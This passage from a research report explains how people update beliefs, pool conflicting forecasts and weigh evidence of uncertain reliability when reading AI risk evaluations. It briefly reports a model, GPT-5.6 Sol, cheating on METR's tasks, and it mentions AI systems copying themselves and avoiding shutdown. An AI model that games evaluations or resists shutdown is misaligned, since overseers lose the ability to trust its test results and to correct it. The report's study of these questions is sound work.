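This average is smallest when log q matches the fraction inside the square brackets, apart from a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In logarithms, then, the best affordable belief is a weighted average of the Bayesian posterior and the old belief. The posterior is itself the prior multiplied by the likelihood, so log p contains one full copy of log q₀. Adding the c copies from the cost term and dividing by 1 + c leaves exactly one copy of the prior, and

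q ∝ q₀ × likelihood^(1/(1 + c))

The penalty for changing belief, c, therefore reduces the weight of the evidence but not that of the prior. The power 1/(1 + c) is the likelihood exponent, alpha. If c is 0, alpha is 1 and the person follows Bayes' rule. If c is 1, alpha is one half, and a likelihood ratio of 10 counts as √10, or about 3.2. Alpha is never above 1, so someone who updates this way never overreacts to evidence.

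Zhu and colleagues do not assume that people consciously solve this problem. Many approximate methods get closer to the right answer the longer they run, and a person who stops early ends up between her old belief and the correct one. A later journal article, *Computation-Limited Bayesian Updating* (2025), reports that the theory's predictions agree with those of several detailed models of how people might approximate Bayes' rule.

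### The evidence from urn experiments

Psychologists have studied updating since the 1960s with a simple game. The experimenter fills one bag with mostly red chips and another with mostly blue ones, tells the participants the proportions, and secretly picks a bag. She shows them some chips drawn from it and asks how likely it is that they came from the mostly red bag. Bayes' rule gives the correct answer, so she can measure how far each participant falls short of it or overshoots.

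The economist Daniel Benjamin collected data from many such experiments in a 2019 survey. Researchers usually analyse them with the equation

log posterior odds = α × log likelihood ratio + β × log prior odds

in which Bayes' rule sets both exponents to 1. The computation-limited theory allows α to be lower but requires β to be 1. Zhu and colleagues took estimates from eight of the papers in Benjamin's collection and averaged those that came with standard errors. The mean exponent was 0.47 on the likelihood (95% interval 0.46 to 0.48) and 0.90 on the prior (0.88 to 0.91).

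The first number fits the theory, but the second does not quite, because people in these experiments also gave slightly too little weight to the prior, which a cost on changing belief cannot explain. The intervals are also much too narrow to describe people in general, because the averaging method gives the most precise studies the most weight and the intervals are calculated as if every study were estimating the same true value. When Zhu and colleagues ran their own regressions on 127 observations from four papers, they got weights of 0.33 (0.29 to 0.36) on the likelihood and 0.95 (0.90 to 1.00) on the prior. The two estimates of α differ by far more than either interval would suggest, so "between a third and a half" is a fairer summary.

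The official in the earlier example starts with a 10% chance of a dangerous capability and should move to 53% after an alarm with a likelihood ratio of 10. If she raises the likelihood ratio to the power 0.47, she treats it as 2.95 and reaches only 25%. If she also raises the prior odds to the measured power of 0.90, she reaches about 29%, because this moves the prior odds closer to even.

The shortfall persists when more evidence arrives. After a second, independent alarm of the same strength, a Bayesian would put the probability of danger at 92%. Someone with the theory's exponents of 0.47 and 1 would put it at 49%, still below even odds.

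Underreaction can also leave people too worried rather than too complacent. For a normally distributed result, raising the likelihood to the power 0.47 multiplies its precision by 0.47, so the official reading the biology trial would respond as if it had enrolled 72 people instead of 153. Her update weight would be 0.53 rather than 0.71. Because the trial was reassuring news for her, underreacting to it would leave her too worried, and she would put the chance that AI at least doubles novices' success at 29% when it should be 18%.

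Zhu and colleagues point to two other patterns that fit their theory. In the urn data, α falls as the evidence becomes more informative. The theory reproduces this if the total cost is fixed, so that c varies from case to case. Adults also give the Bayesian answer more often than young children do. The theory matches this if we assume that c falls steadily with age, but the match depends mostly on that assumption.

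Other explanations for low exponents are at least as old. People may misjudge the likelihoods, struggle to combine several pieces of information, or avoid giving extreme answers. Discounting the evidence can even be right if someone suspects the stated odds are wrong.

If the effort of thinking is what limits people, larger rewards for accuracy should improve their performance. In *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025) reanalysed experiments that varied the reward for a correct answer in visual tasks. In one task, people judged whether a display of 100 balls contained 49 red ones or 51. They were right 67% of the time when a correct answer earned a 5% chance of a cash prize, and 75% of the time when it earned a 95% chance. Larger rewards also improved attention in most of the other tasks, but not when people had to judge the size of an angle. This suggests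 that attention is partly a matter of effort, though making the chance of a prize 19 times as high raised accuracy by only eight percentage points in the ball task. The experiments also tested perception, and reading a technical report requires other skills.

### Weak signals and strong signals

Almost all the urn experiments used fairly strong evidence. In the single-draw experiments in Benjamin's survey, the bag's main colour always made up at least 60% of the chips, which gives a likelihood ratio of at least 1.5. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2024) tested a much wider range of evidence strengths and found that people overreact to weak evidence.

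Augenblick and colleagues' first experiment had 500 online participants and used two decks of cards, a green one with more spades and a purple one with more diamonds (or the reverse). A computer picked a deck at random and drew one card, and participants gave the probability that the card came from each deck. The experiment used 16 strengths of evidence, with the main suit making up between 50.5% of its deck at the weakest and 95% at the strongest. Decks had 337 or 1,665 cards, which made the arithmetic hard to do in one's head.

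An earlier version of the paper, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2023), gives the most detailed results. People updated too little when the main suit made up more than about two-thirds of the deck, as in the older experiments. They updated too much when it made up less than 60%, and they treated the weakest evidence as if it were twice as strong as it was. The fitted curve crosses from one error to the other at 64%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8.

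A dislike of answering "50%" cannot explain the overreaction, because 69 of 72 answers were exactly 50% when the suits were balanced and the card meant nothing.

The researchers define the strength S of a piece of evidence as the size of the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. On average, people responded as if the strength were

perceived strength = 0.88 × S^0.76

By this formula, people treat a likelihood ratio of 10 as about 5.3, and one of 1.2 as about 1.27. The second error is small, but it can accumulate if someone reads many weak results one at a time. Starting from a 10% chance, ten independent results with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 should bring a person to 41%. Someone who follows the formula each time would reach 55%.

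That sum assumes that people treat every new result as they treated a single card. When participants saw three cards at once, they gave them less weight than a single card that carried the same information. Piccione and Rubinstein, in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, describe a related mistake, in which people do not see that two weak signs of a rare event can together be strong evidence for it. Imagine an event with a 1% chance and two independent warnings, each with a likelihood ratio of 10. Either warning alone raises the probability to about 9%, but the two together raise it to about 50%. Anyone who averages the warnings will stay at 9%. ("Weak" here means that each warning leaves the event unlikely. As card draws, these would count as strong.)

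The same errors affected which evidence people sought out. In another part of the card experiment, participants could pay to see up to three cards. Most bought at least one card when the evidence was too weak to be worth the price. When the main suit made up 73% of the deck and buying all three was the best choice, 81% bought fewer. A government body with similar habits would commission too many uninformative tests and too few expensive tests that could settle a question.

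### The same pattern outside the card game

Because a card game with awkward fractions is much like a maths exam, Augenblick and colleagues ran a third experiment with 500 basketball fans. The fans were given no odds and estimated a team's chance of winning before and after a basket or a miss. The researchers used an independent statistical estimate as the correct answer. A basket late in a close game is much stronger evidence about the winner than one near the start. On average, the fans overreacted to events in the first quarter and underreacted to those in the fourth.

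The researchers also studied betting on about 260,000 sporting events and roughly 20 years of prices for options on the S&P 500 share index. Nobody knows the correct probabilities in these markets, so the researchers used a property of all Bayesian beliefs. The movement of a series of probabilities is the sum of its squared changes, and the uncertainty of a probability π is π(1 − π). For a Bayesian, movement must on average equal the fall in uncertainty, because beliefs should change only when there is something to learn.

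A belief that starts at 50%, for example, has an uncertainty of 0.25. That uncertainty falls to zero once the outcome is known, so the total movement should average 0.25 over many such questions. A forecaster who swings between 30% and 70% five times has already accumulated 0.8 of movement. If this happens regularly, she is overreacting to news.

In the options market, prices moved too much when expiry was months away and each day's news was only weakly informative. In the last two weeks, when news was much more informative, they moved by the right amount or too little. Sports betting showed broadly the same pattern. This evidence is less direct than the experiments because prices reflect traders' appetite for risk as well as their beliefs. But the people setting the prices had real money at stake, which gave them a strong incentive to be accurate.

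### Noisy perception of strength

Augenblick and colleagues explain both errors with one mechanism. People can usually tell which way a piece of evidence points, but have only a rough idea of how strong it is. Someone who knows her estimate of the strength is unreliable should move it towards the usual strength of that kind of evidence. This raises her estimate for weak evidence and lowers it for strong evidence.

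The mathematics is the update weight again, applied this time to the strength of the evidence instead of the size of the risk. If the strengths of signals and the errors in perceiving them both follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the person should give her own reading of the strength a weight of

b = variance of true strengths / (variance of true strengths + variance of perception errors)

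and the usual strength the remaining 1 − b. This produces the power curve that fitted the card data, with b as the exponent. An exponent of 0.76 means that the errors have a variance about a third as large as that of the strengths themselves. In the extreme case where b is zero, the person responds to all evidence pointing in the same direction by the same amount.

In 2023, the economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber proposed a closely related idea called cognitive uncertainty, which is a person's awareness that her answer to a problem may be wrong. They measured it by asking people how sure they were of their answers. People who were less sure gave answers closer to some default. In updating problems the default is the prior, so this version of the theory predicts that uncertain people will underreact overall.

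The two accounts differ over what people are unsure about. Card players know that a spade favours the green deck, so when they are unsure how much to update, they default to a moderate update towards green. Someone who cannot tell which way the evidence points will default to not updating at all. In a follow-up to the card game, Augenblick and colleagues asked people how certain they were of their answers. Those who were less certain overreacted more to weak evidence and underreacted more to strong evidence.

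Many AI evaluation results do not clearly point to higher or lower risk. When a model fails every hazardous task, an official may not know whether that is a sign of safety or of a poor test. When GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks, the same attempts supported a time horizon of either 11 hours or over 270 hours. An official who sees both readings may well keep her existing view, even if one of them would justify a large change.

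### When imprecision dampens a response

Less precise information should produce a smaller response when the distributions are bell curves, but until recently nobody had established how far beyond bell curves this holds. *Imprecision Attenuates Updating* (Vaeth, 2026) proves that it holds whenever the errors are symmetric and the prior is symmetric and "log-concave", which roughly means that it has a single peak and no heavy tails. Under those conditions, a more precise result always brings the average belief closer to the result. This can fail if the prior is lopsided.

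Beliefs about catastrophic risk are often lopsided. Suppose an official thinks a model will probably do 1 unit of harm, but sees a 10% chance that it will do 10 units. Her average estimate is 1.9. An evaluation then produces an estimate of 3, with a standard deviation of 4. Although this is higher than her average, it is about four times as probable if the true harm is 1 as it is if the true harm is 10. Her probability of the bad case should therefore fall to under 3%, and her average estimate to 1.24. If the evaluation had produced the same result with a standard deviation of 8, her average should fall only to 1.65, so the noisier evaluation would leave her closer to 3.

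This official followed Bayes' rule exactly, but an observer who saw only the averages would conclude that she had moved the wrong way and paid more attention to worse evidence. The same problem affects research on cognitive uncertainty. Vaeth notes that a key piece of evidence for the theory is that people who report more uncertainty also respond less. That supports the theory only where imprecision should reduce the response.

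### Which predictions separate the explanations

The accounts' predictions agree for strong evidence but differ for weak evidence. The table shows the updated probability each predicts for someone who starts at 10%. The "cost" column uses the likelihood ratio raised to the power 0.47 and an unchanged prior, and the "noisy strength" column uses the curve from the card experiment.

| Likelihood ratio | Bayes' rule | Cost of changing belief | Noisy strength |
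|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 11.8% | 10.8% | 12.4% |
| 2 | 18.2% | 13.3% | 17.8% |
| 10 | 52.6% | 24.7% | 36.9% |
| 20 | 69.0% | 31.2% | 45.7% |

Overreaction to weak evidence counts against the cost theory as a complete account, because the theory's exponent cannot exceed 1. Assuming a fixed total cost does not solve this problem, since it only changes how far below 1 the exponent falls.

The two explanations also make different predictions about skill. If the effort of thinking explains the errors, people who find thinking easier should give more weight to all evidence. If a noisy sense of the evidence's strength explains them, these people should give more weight to strong evidence and less to weak. The card experiment's results support the noise explanation. On a scale where 1 is the Bayesian weight, participants who got all three questions right on a short test of careful reasoning gave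 strong evidence 0.15 more weight, and weak evidence 0.52 less, than those who got none right. With practice over the twelve rounds, participants' responses to both kinds of evidence also moved closer to Bayes' rule.

Neither theory accounts for everything. In *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating*, Chan, Charness and colleagues (2025) showed students a grid of 100 black and white squares and picked one square at random. The share of white squares was the prior probability that the chosen square was white. The students then saw a test result about the square's colour that was right 60% or 80% of the time. They had either a quarter of a second or up to 30 seconds to look at the grid. With more time, they were more confident in their prior and changed their estimates less in response to the test.

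When a claim is simply true or false, the Bayesian answer depends only on the average prior probability. Someone who is certain that the chance is 40% and someone who thinks it could be 30% or 50% should therefore react to the same test result in the same way. Chan and colleagues say that the standard theory of noisy thinking cannot explain their finding on its own. Every student in their study did the quick version first, so practice or boredom may explain part of the difference. If the effect is real, officials who have followed a question for years may resist new evidence about it more than their knowledge justifies.

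The weak-and-strong pattern may also depend on how simple the evidence is. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* proposes that people start from what experience has taught them to expect and adjust only partly for each feature of a problem. It finds that neglecting one feature produces the pattern from the card game, but that the pattern can fail when people neglect several at once. An AI evaluation has many features that a reader could neglect, including the number of tasks, the effort put into elicitation and how the testers scored cheating.

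### From card decks to evaluation reports

In the card and urn experiments, researchers can tell when an answer is wrong because they set the prior and announce the odds. An official reading about an alarm usually has to guess how often a harmless model would have set it off. Nobody else knows the true likelihood ratio either, so nobody can calculate her exponent.

Her low response may reflect a firm prior, in which case a small k is correct, or it may reflect doubt about the test. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the alarm works as described, going off for 80% of dangerous models and 8% of harmless ones, or that it goes off at random 44% of the time. She should then give an alarm a likelihood ratio of 2.4 instead of 10. A researcher who assumed the published rates were correct would record an exponent of 0.38 and attribute it to limited processing, even though she had updated correctly.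 To tell these cases apart, researchers need to ask officials what they believe and how far they trust the source before showing them the result.

Whether people underreact or overreact to evidence also depends on the kind of question they are answering. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2022) gave people the same information and asked them either to infer a hidden state or to forecast a future outcome. People underreacted when they inferred and overreacted when they forecast. *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting* (Bastianello and Imas, 2025) describes the same split across the wider literature, with mostly underreaction in laboratory inference and mostly overreaction in surveys of economic forecasts. "Can this model help someone build a weapon?" is a question about a hidden state, and "How many AI-assisted attacks will there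 be next year?" is a forecast. An official might underreact to an evaluation when answering the first question and overreact to it when answering the second.

For these reasons, we should not assume that an exponent of 0.47 or a crossover at a likelihood ratio of 1.8 describes officials. The exponent varies between sets of urn experiments, and the crossover moved from 61% to 68% when the card decks were larger. The more general finding, that people respond too little to differences in the strength of evidence, is more likely to apply to officials, since it appeared among card players, basketball fans and traders. Officials who give too little weight to a study's precision would be making much the same mistake.

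The method that Augenblick and colleagues used on market prices could test how officials update, without anyone having to know the right probabilities. Officials or their advisers would record their probabilities on many dated questions, such as whether a model will complete a given simulated attack by the end of the year, and revise them as reports come in. Once the outcomes were known, researchers could compare how much the probabilities had moved with how much uncertainty had fallen, and see whether officials had revised too much after weak reports and too little after strong ones.

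## Weighing sources that conflict or whose reliability is unknown

Officials usually hear from developers, government institutes and outside experts who contradict each other, and they have to decide how much weight to give each one.

Estimates of AI risk can differ by a factor of more than 100, even after long debate. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, asked 22 people for the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Eleven were sceptics, mostly "superforecasters" with very good records at predicting world events, and eleven were experts who were already concerned about AI. The median sceptic began at 0.1% and the median concerned participant at 25%, 250 times as high. They then spent eight weeks reading and arguing with each other, for a median of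 80 hours among the sceptics and 31 among the concerned. The medians ended at 0.12% and 20%. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out, not because of the debate.

Rosenberg and colleagues chose these people because they disagreed, so the gap does not describe experts in general. But it is a good test of any method for combining opinions.

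### Two ways to average

An adviser who wants one number from 0.1% and 25% can add them and divide by two, which gives 12.6%. She can also average the odds, using the geometric mean. The odds are 1 to 999 and 1 to 3, so

√(1/999 × 1/3) ≈ 0.018

which is a probability of about 1.8%. The first answer is seven times the second, and the only difference is the formula.

The ordinary average is right if the decision-maker thinks exactly one forecaster is correct and has no idea which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for it using a similar case, in which one expert says 10%, another says 1%, and the listener knows nothing about the subject or which expert to trust.

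The geometric mean makes more sense if the forecasters have seen much the same evidence and interpreted it differently. It also gives the same result whether the adviser pools the forecasts before or after updating on new evidence. If an alarm with a likelihood ratio of 10 goes off, she gets 15% either way. With the ordinary average, she gets 59% if she pools before updating and 39% if each forecaster updates before she pools.

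The adviser can fix this flaw in averaging, but only by reweighting the forecasters according to how well each predicted the evidence. Suppose the evidence is the alarm from the earlier example, which goes off for 80% of dangerous models and 8% of harmless ones. The concerned forecaster gave the alarm a 26% chance of going off and the sceptic gave it 8%, so the alarm favours the concerned forecaster. If the adviser shifts their weights from 50:50 to 76:24, she gets 59% whether she averages or updates first.

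The geometric mean's weakness is that one very confident person can dominate it. If the sceptic had said one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the ordinary average would have stayed at about 12.5%, but the geometric mean would have dropped to 0.06%. The geometric mean has done better than the ordinary average on large sets of questions with known answers, but few of those questions were about events this unlikely.

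### Sources that share evidence

Both kinds of average always fall between the forecasts, which is wrong when the sources have separate evidence pointing the same way. The official who went from 10% to 53% after one alarm should go to 92% after a second, independent one. If the second alarm is another write-up of the first test, she should stay at 53%.

In most real cases, sources are partly dependent on each other. METR's judgement of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, relied partly on OpenAI's own test scores, so anyone who treats the two as independent sources counts some of the evidence twice. The design effect for related test items gives a rough estimate of how much this overlap reduces the value of the evidence. If m sources are equally good and their errors have a correlation of ρ, they are worth about m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent sources. Five assessments with a correlation of 0.6 are therefore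 worth about 1.5 independent ones.

People often treat overlapping sources as independent, even when they are told exactly how the sources overlap. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked participants to estimate the number of items in an imaginary container. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate. One group saw all four estimates, for instance 12, 9, 10 and 0, and only had to average them to get the best answer, 7.75. The other group saw A's estimate of 12, plus the average of A and B (10.5), of A and C (11) and of A and D (6). Both groups had the same information, because anyone who knows that A's estimate was 12 can work out that B's was 9, and do the same for C and D. But a person who simply averages the four numbers shown to the second group gets 9.88, because A's estimate is included in all of them.

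In their appendix, Enke and Zimmermann report answers on a scale where 0 is correct and 1 is the answer of someone who ignores the overlap completely. The median was 0.68 in the group with overlapping messages and 0.05 in the other, with 47 people in each. Most people either handled the overlap correctly or ignored it almost entirely, so the median does not describe a typical person.

Higher stakes hardly helped, with a median of 0.65. Participants could do the arithmetic once they noticed that there was something to correct. The neglect essentially disappeared when there were only two messages to combine, and most people got the right answer when they worked with both the overlapping and the separate versions. This is fairly encouraging for officials, since a report can list which of its sources used the same test data. But officials usually lack the diagram that participants had, which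 showed who had talked to whom.

### Belief and Plausibility

Pooling assumes that a single probability can express each expert's view. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability hides the difference between randomness and ignorance. He gives the example of a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank, and asks how likely a star is on the next roll.

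One side certainly has a star, so the evidence supports a star to a degree of 1/6, which Lohn calls the Belief. Two sides certainly do not have one, so the other four might, and the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. Someone who has to give a single probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star. If all six sides were visible, the three numbers would be the same.

Lohn writes an expert's view as a triplet [C, N, I]: the certainty that a catastrophe will happen, the certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The three add up to 1, and

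Belief = C

Plausibility = 1 − N = C + I

probability = C / (C + N)

The concerned group's 25% could then mean different things. An expert with the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] knows everything relevant and thinks the outcome is like the roll of a four-sided die with one bad side. An expert with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] has almost no evidence, and a quarter of it points to catastrophe. Both give a probability of 25%, but the Plausibility is 0.25 for the first expert and 0.997 for the second.

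The two groups might agree about how strong the evidence for catastrophe is. Sceptics with [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and concerned experts with [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] would have the same Belief, but their probabilities would differ by a factor of 250. They would disagree about how strong the evidence *against* catastrophe is. Lohn does not claim that the groups think this, since nobody asked them. He recommends that policymakers also ask experts how strong the evidence is that an event will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

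The questions seem useful even if one rejects the mathematics. The conversion to a probability is less reliable. Dividing C by C + N leaves out the ignorance, while another common method splits it evenly between the two outcomes and gives the second expert a probability of 49.9%, not 25%. An analyst who works backwards from a stated probability to a triplet is therefore assuming a lot about what the expert meant.

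### The two witnesses

To combine sources, Lohn uses a version of an old courtroom example. Mrs. Peacock, who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard of a murder. Her testimony gives a Belief of 0.8 that he did it. It gives no Belief that he is innocent, because if she is unreliable her testimony tells the jury nothing. Then Miss Scarlett, who is 75% reliable, accuses Professor Plum. If there was only one murderer and the witnesses are independent, there are four cases:

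| Mrs. Peacock | Miss Scarlett | Weight | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Unreliable | 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 | Mustard did it |
| Unreliable | Reliable | 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 | Plum did it |
| Unreliable | Unreliable | 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 | Nothing |
| Reliable | Reliable | 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60 | Impossible |

The last row is the conflict. Dempster's rule, the standard way to combine evidence in this theory, deletes that row and divides the others by 0.40, which gives 0.50 for Mustard, 0.375 for Plum and 0.125 for ignorance. Mustard's guilt then has a Belief of 0.50 and a Plausibility of 0.625. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance instead, which leaves 0.20 for Mustard, 0.15 for Plum and 0.65 for ignorance. Under this rule, Mustard's guilt has a Belief of 0.20 and a Plausibility of 0.85.

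The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh raised the best-known objection to Dempster's rule with a medical case. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour a 1% chance. A second doctor is 99% sure that the patient has concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. The tumour is the only diagnosis both consider possible, so its combined weight is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards the other 0.9999 as conflict and rescales the tumour to 100%, even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

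Defenders of Dempster's rule blame the inputs. The first doctor gave concussion no chance and the second gave meningitis none. If both are right about what they rule out, a tumour is the only possibility left, and Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The defenders would instead allow for doctors' mistakes. If each doctor is 90% reliable, Dempster's rule gives meningitis and concussion about 47% each and the tumour 1%, and leaves 5% unassigned to any one diagnosis, which is what most people would expect. Another option is to drop the scaling and use something like Yager's rule, or to report the amount of conflict as a finding in its own right.

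The first reply is convincing as mathematics, but it requires someone to supply the reliabilities. Nobody has a figure for how reliable an AI forecaster is about catastrophe. Lohn's own calculations show how much depends on such choices. He takes two imaginary experts who give catastrophe 15% and 20%, and combines them in several ways:

| How the analyst treats the two experts | Belief | Plausibility |
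|---|---|---|
| The rest of each view is ignorance | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| The rest is evidence against, Dempster's rule | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| The rest is evidence against, Yager's rule | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Each expert is 30% reliable, Dempster's rule | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| Each is 30% reliable, and they read the same evidence | 0.05 | 0.75 |

The last row uses logarithmic pooling, which is closely related to the geometric mean of the odds. Lohn concedes that such varied results are an important shortcoming, and says he aims to describe risk better, not to measure it more accurately. That seems the right way to take the proposal, because a minister can learn something from "There is little evidence for this and little against it" that "25%" does not convey. Calculating a combined Belief to two decimal places adds very little. There is also no evidence yet that officials understand Belief and Plausibility better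 than they understand a probability with a range.

### Should these probabilities inform policy at all?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not use these probabilities at all. They write that a government owes people a justification for restricting what they do, and that there are only three ways to justify a probability.

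One way to estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction is to count past cases, as car insurers do, but nothing in the past resembles it closely enough. Another is to calculate from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they know how often small ones hit the Earth and can extrapolate to large ones, but no such theory exists for AI. That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the forecasting tournament that preceded the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the middle half of AI experts put the probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

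Trusting the forecaster with the best track record does not guard against exaggeration of very rare risks, because no real track record is long enough to reveal it. Narayanan and Kapoor show this with a thought experiment. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event. Forecaster G does too, but never gives a probability below 1%, so he hugely exaggerates very rare risks. Their forecasts differ on only about one event in a hundred, and the difference in their scores on those events is tiny. Showing that F is better would take roughly a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another.

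They also suspect that the numbers are too high. People who think AI is enormously powerful are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about catastrophes are more likely to take up forecasting. Under some scoring rules, the penalty for giving 0% to something that then happens is unlimited, so an unsure forecaster does better to err upwards.

In defense of forecasts, the blogger Scott Alexander has argued that nothing is wrong in principle with giving a probability to a unique event. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree, and say they object to the quality of these particular forecasts. People who run forecasting tournaments make the more practical argument that, without numbers, it is hard to tell how far apart two experts are, since both may call the risk "serious".

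A reader of the essay raised what is probably the hardest objection for it to answer. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk, but they can't easily know this if nobody can estimate the risk. They want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. They would presumably answer that the burden of proof lies with those who want to limit other people's freedom, as they say elsewhere in the essay, but that is a political view that no forecast could settle.

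The argument about track records is very good, but it weakens support for the low estimates as well as the high ones, because it shows that nobody can verify whether a forecast of 1% is more accurate than one of 0.01%. It does less to weaken the rough claim that informed people's estimates run from nearly zero to 25%. The exact number may also matter less than the argument about it suggests. One of the sceptics in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues thought that a 1% and a 25% chance of losing most of humanity called for the same policy response, because both were far too high.

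Narayanan and Kapoor do see a use for forecasts of nearer events, such as how models will score on a given test or what AI will do to jobs, because forecasters can build a track record on them. The dated questions that could test how officials update are about events of this kind.

### Why the experts disagree

The evidence suggests that differences in information explain only a small part of why experts disagree, so an official may not be able to resolve the disagreement by finding the better-informed experts and following them.

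Rosenberg and colleagues looked for questions with answers due by 2030 that would bring sceptics and concerned participants closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Yet they calculated that learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Forecasters made these estimates in spring 2023 and might answer differently now.

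The two sides agreed on more than a reader might expect from their headline numbers. Both thought that AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 (medians of 90% and 88%). The sceptics gave a 30% chance of a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. Much of the dispute was about timing, which reflected general views about how the world works. Sceptics tended to assume that big changes are slow and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument, though they said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would shift their views. Concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others.

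*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, mostly academics, whose answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own and that we can always turn them off. The other saw it as an agent that may escape control and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. Still, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

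Many of the experts did not know basic AI safety terms. Only 21% knew at least a fair amount about "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different final goals will pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Those who knew the field better were more worried. Of the people familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest.

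Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. This may be true, but his survey is weak evidence for it. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that view. The causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried are more likely to read about safety. Only about 10% of those invited replied, and most of the safety researchers came through a fellowship that Field was also on.

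The survey tested the idea directly, and the results went against it. Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about powerful technology and one an ordinary news article. Opinions barely moved, and the differences between the texts were not statistically significant. A few minutes of reading is very little education, but the eight weeks in the other study also had little effect.

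*Why They Disagree*, a working paper on interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts the disputed premises into definitions, facts, claims about causes, and moral views. An official can sort the disputed points in two conflicting briefings the same way. A better test could settle a dispute about facts, but not one about what counts as a catastrophe.

### Updating on a test of unknown reliability

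The official in the previous section suspected that a test might be useless, with its alarms occurring at random. She could still work out a likelihood ratio because she thought the test was equally likely to be good or useless. But she may have no basis for those odds, or for any others. This is ambiguity in the narrow sense, which theorists represent by giving her a set of priors instead of one. Here the set has two priors, one under which the test is good and one under which it is useless.

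Economists have studied two main rules for updating such a set of priors. "Full Bayesian" updating applies Bayes' rule to every prior and keeps all the results. "Maximum likelihood" updating, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler analysed in 1993, keeps only the priors that made the evidence most probable and then updates those.

She starts from a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, and a colleague starts from 80%. The table shows the results for both.

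| | Official (10%), alarm | Official (10%), no alarm | Colleague (80%), alarm | Colleague (80%), no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update every prior | 10% to 53% | 2% to 10% | 80% to 98% | 47% to 80% |
| Keep the best fit | 10% | 2% | 98% | 80% |

Under the second rule, the official believes the test when it reassures her and dismisses it when it raises an alarm. Because she thinks danger is unlikely, she would expect a good test to raise an alarm only 15% of the time. A useless test would raise one 44% of the time, so it is the better explanation for an alarm. Her colleague, who expects danger, believes alarms and dismisses reassuring results.

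Now suppose they both see results from two tests of unknown quality, and only one test sounds an alarm. If they took the published error rates at face value, both would become more worried, she at about 19% and he at about 90%, because the alarm is stronger evidence than the silence. If they both keep only the best fit, she ends at 2% and he at 98%. They have moved further apart after reading the same two reports, even though both applied the rule correctly.

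Updating every prior avoids this, but after the two tests the official's probability could be anything from 2% to 53%. The evidence has turned a single number into a wide range, an effect theorists call dilation. Some have proposed a compromise in which she discards only the priors that fit the evidence much worse than the best one. She would still have to choose how much worse is too much, and a rule for acting on the remaining range.

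### Evidence that readers have to interpret

People's beliefs can diverge for a simpler reason. *Updating Beliefs When Evidence Is Open to Interpretation* (Fryer, Harms and Jackson, 2019) models readers who see evidence that could point either way. A reader first uses her existing beliefs to decide what the evidence means, then updates on that interpretation as if it were the evidence itself, so her prior counts twice.

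Two hypothetical advisers put the chance that a model is dangerous at 60% and 40%. They read a perfectly balanced report, so neither should change their estimate. But the first reads it as a warning and the second as reassurance, and each treats that reading as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, which moves them to 75% and 25%. After five such reports, they are at 98% and 2%.

Fryer and colleagues tested this online with summaries of research on climate change and the death penalty. Participants' interpretations of the summaries depended significantly on their prior beliefs, and over half of the participants showed the polarising pattern. Many Americans have fixed opinions on these politically charged topics, so the effect could be weaker for a technical question about an AI model. It could also be stronger, because evaluation results such as a model's failure on every hazardous task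 can be interpreted in many ways.

### Advice from an AI of unknown accuracy

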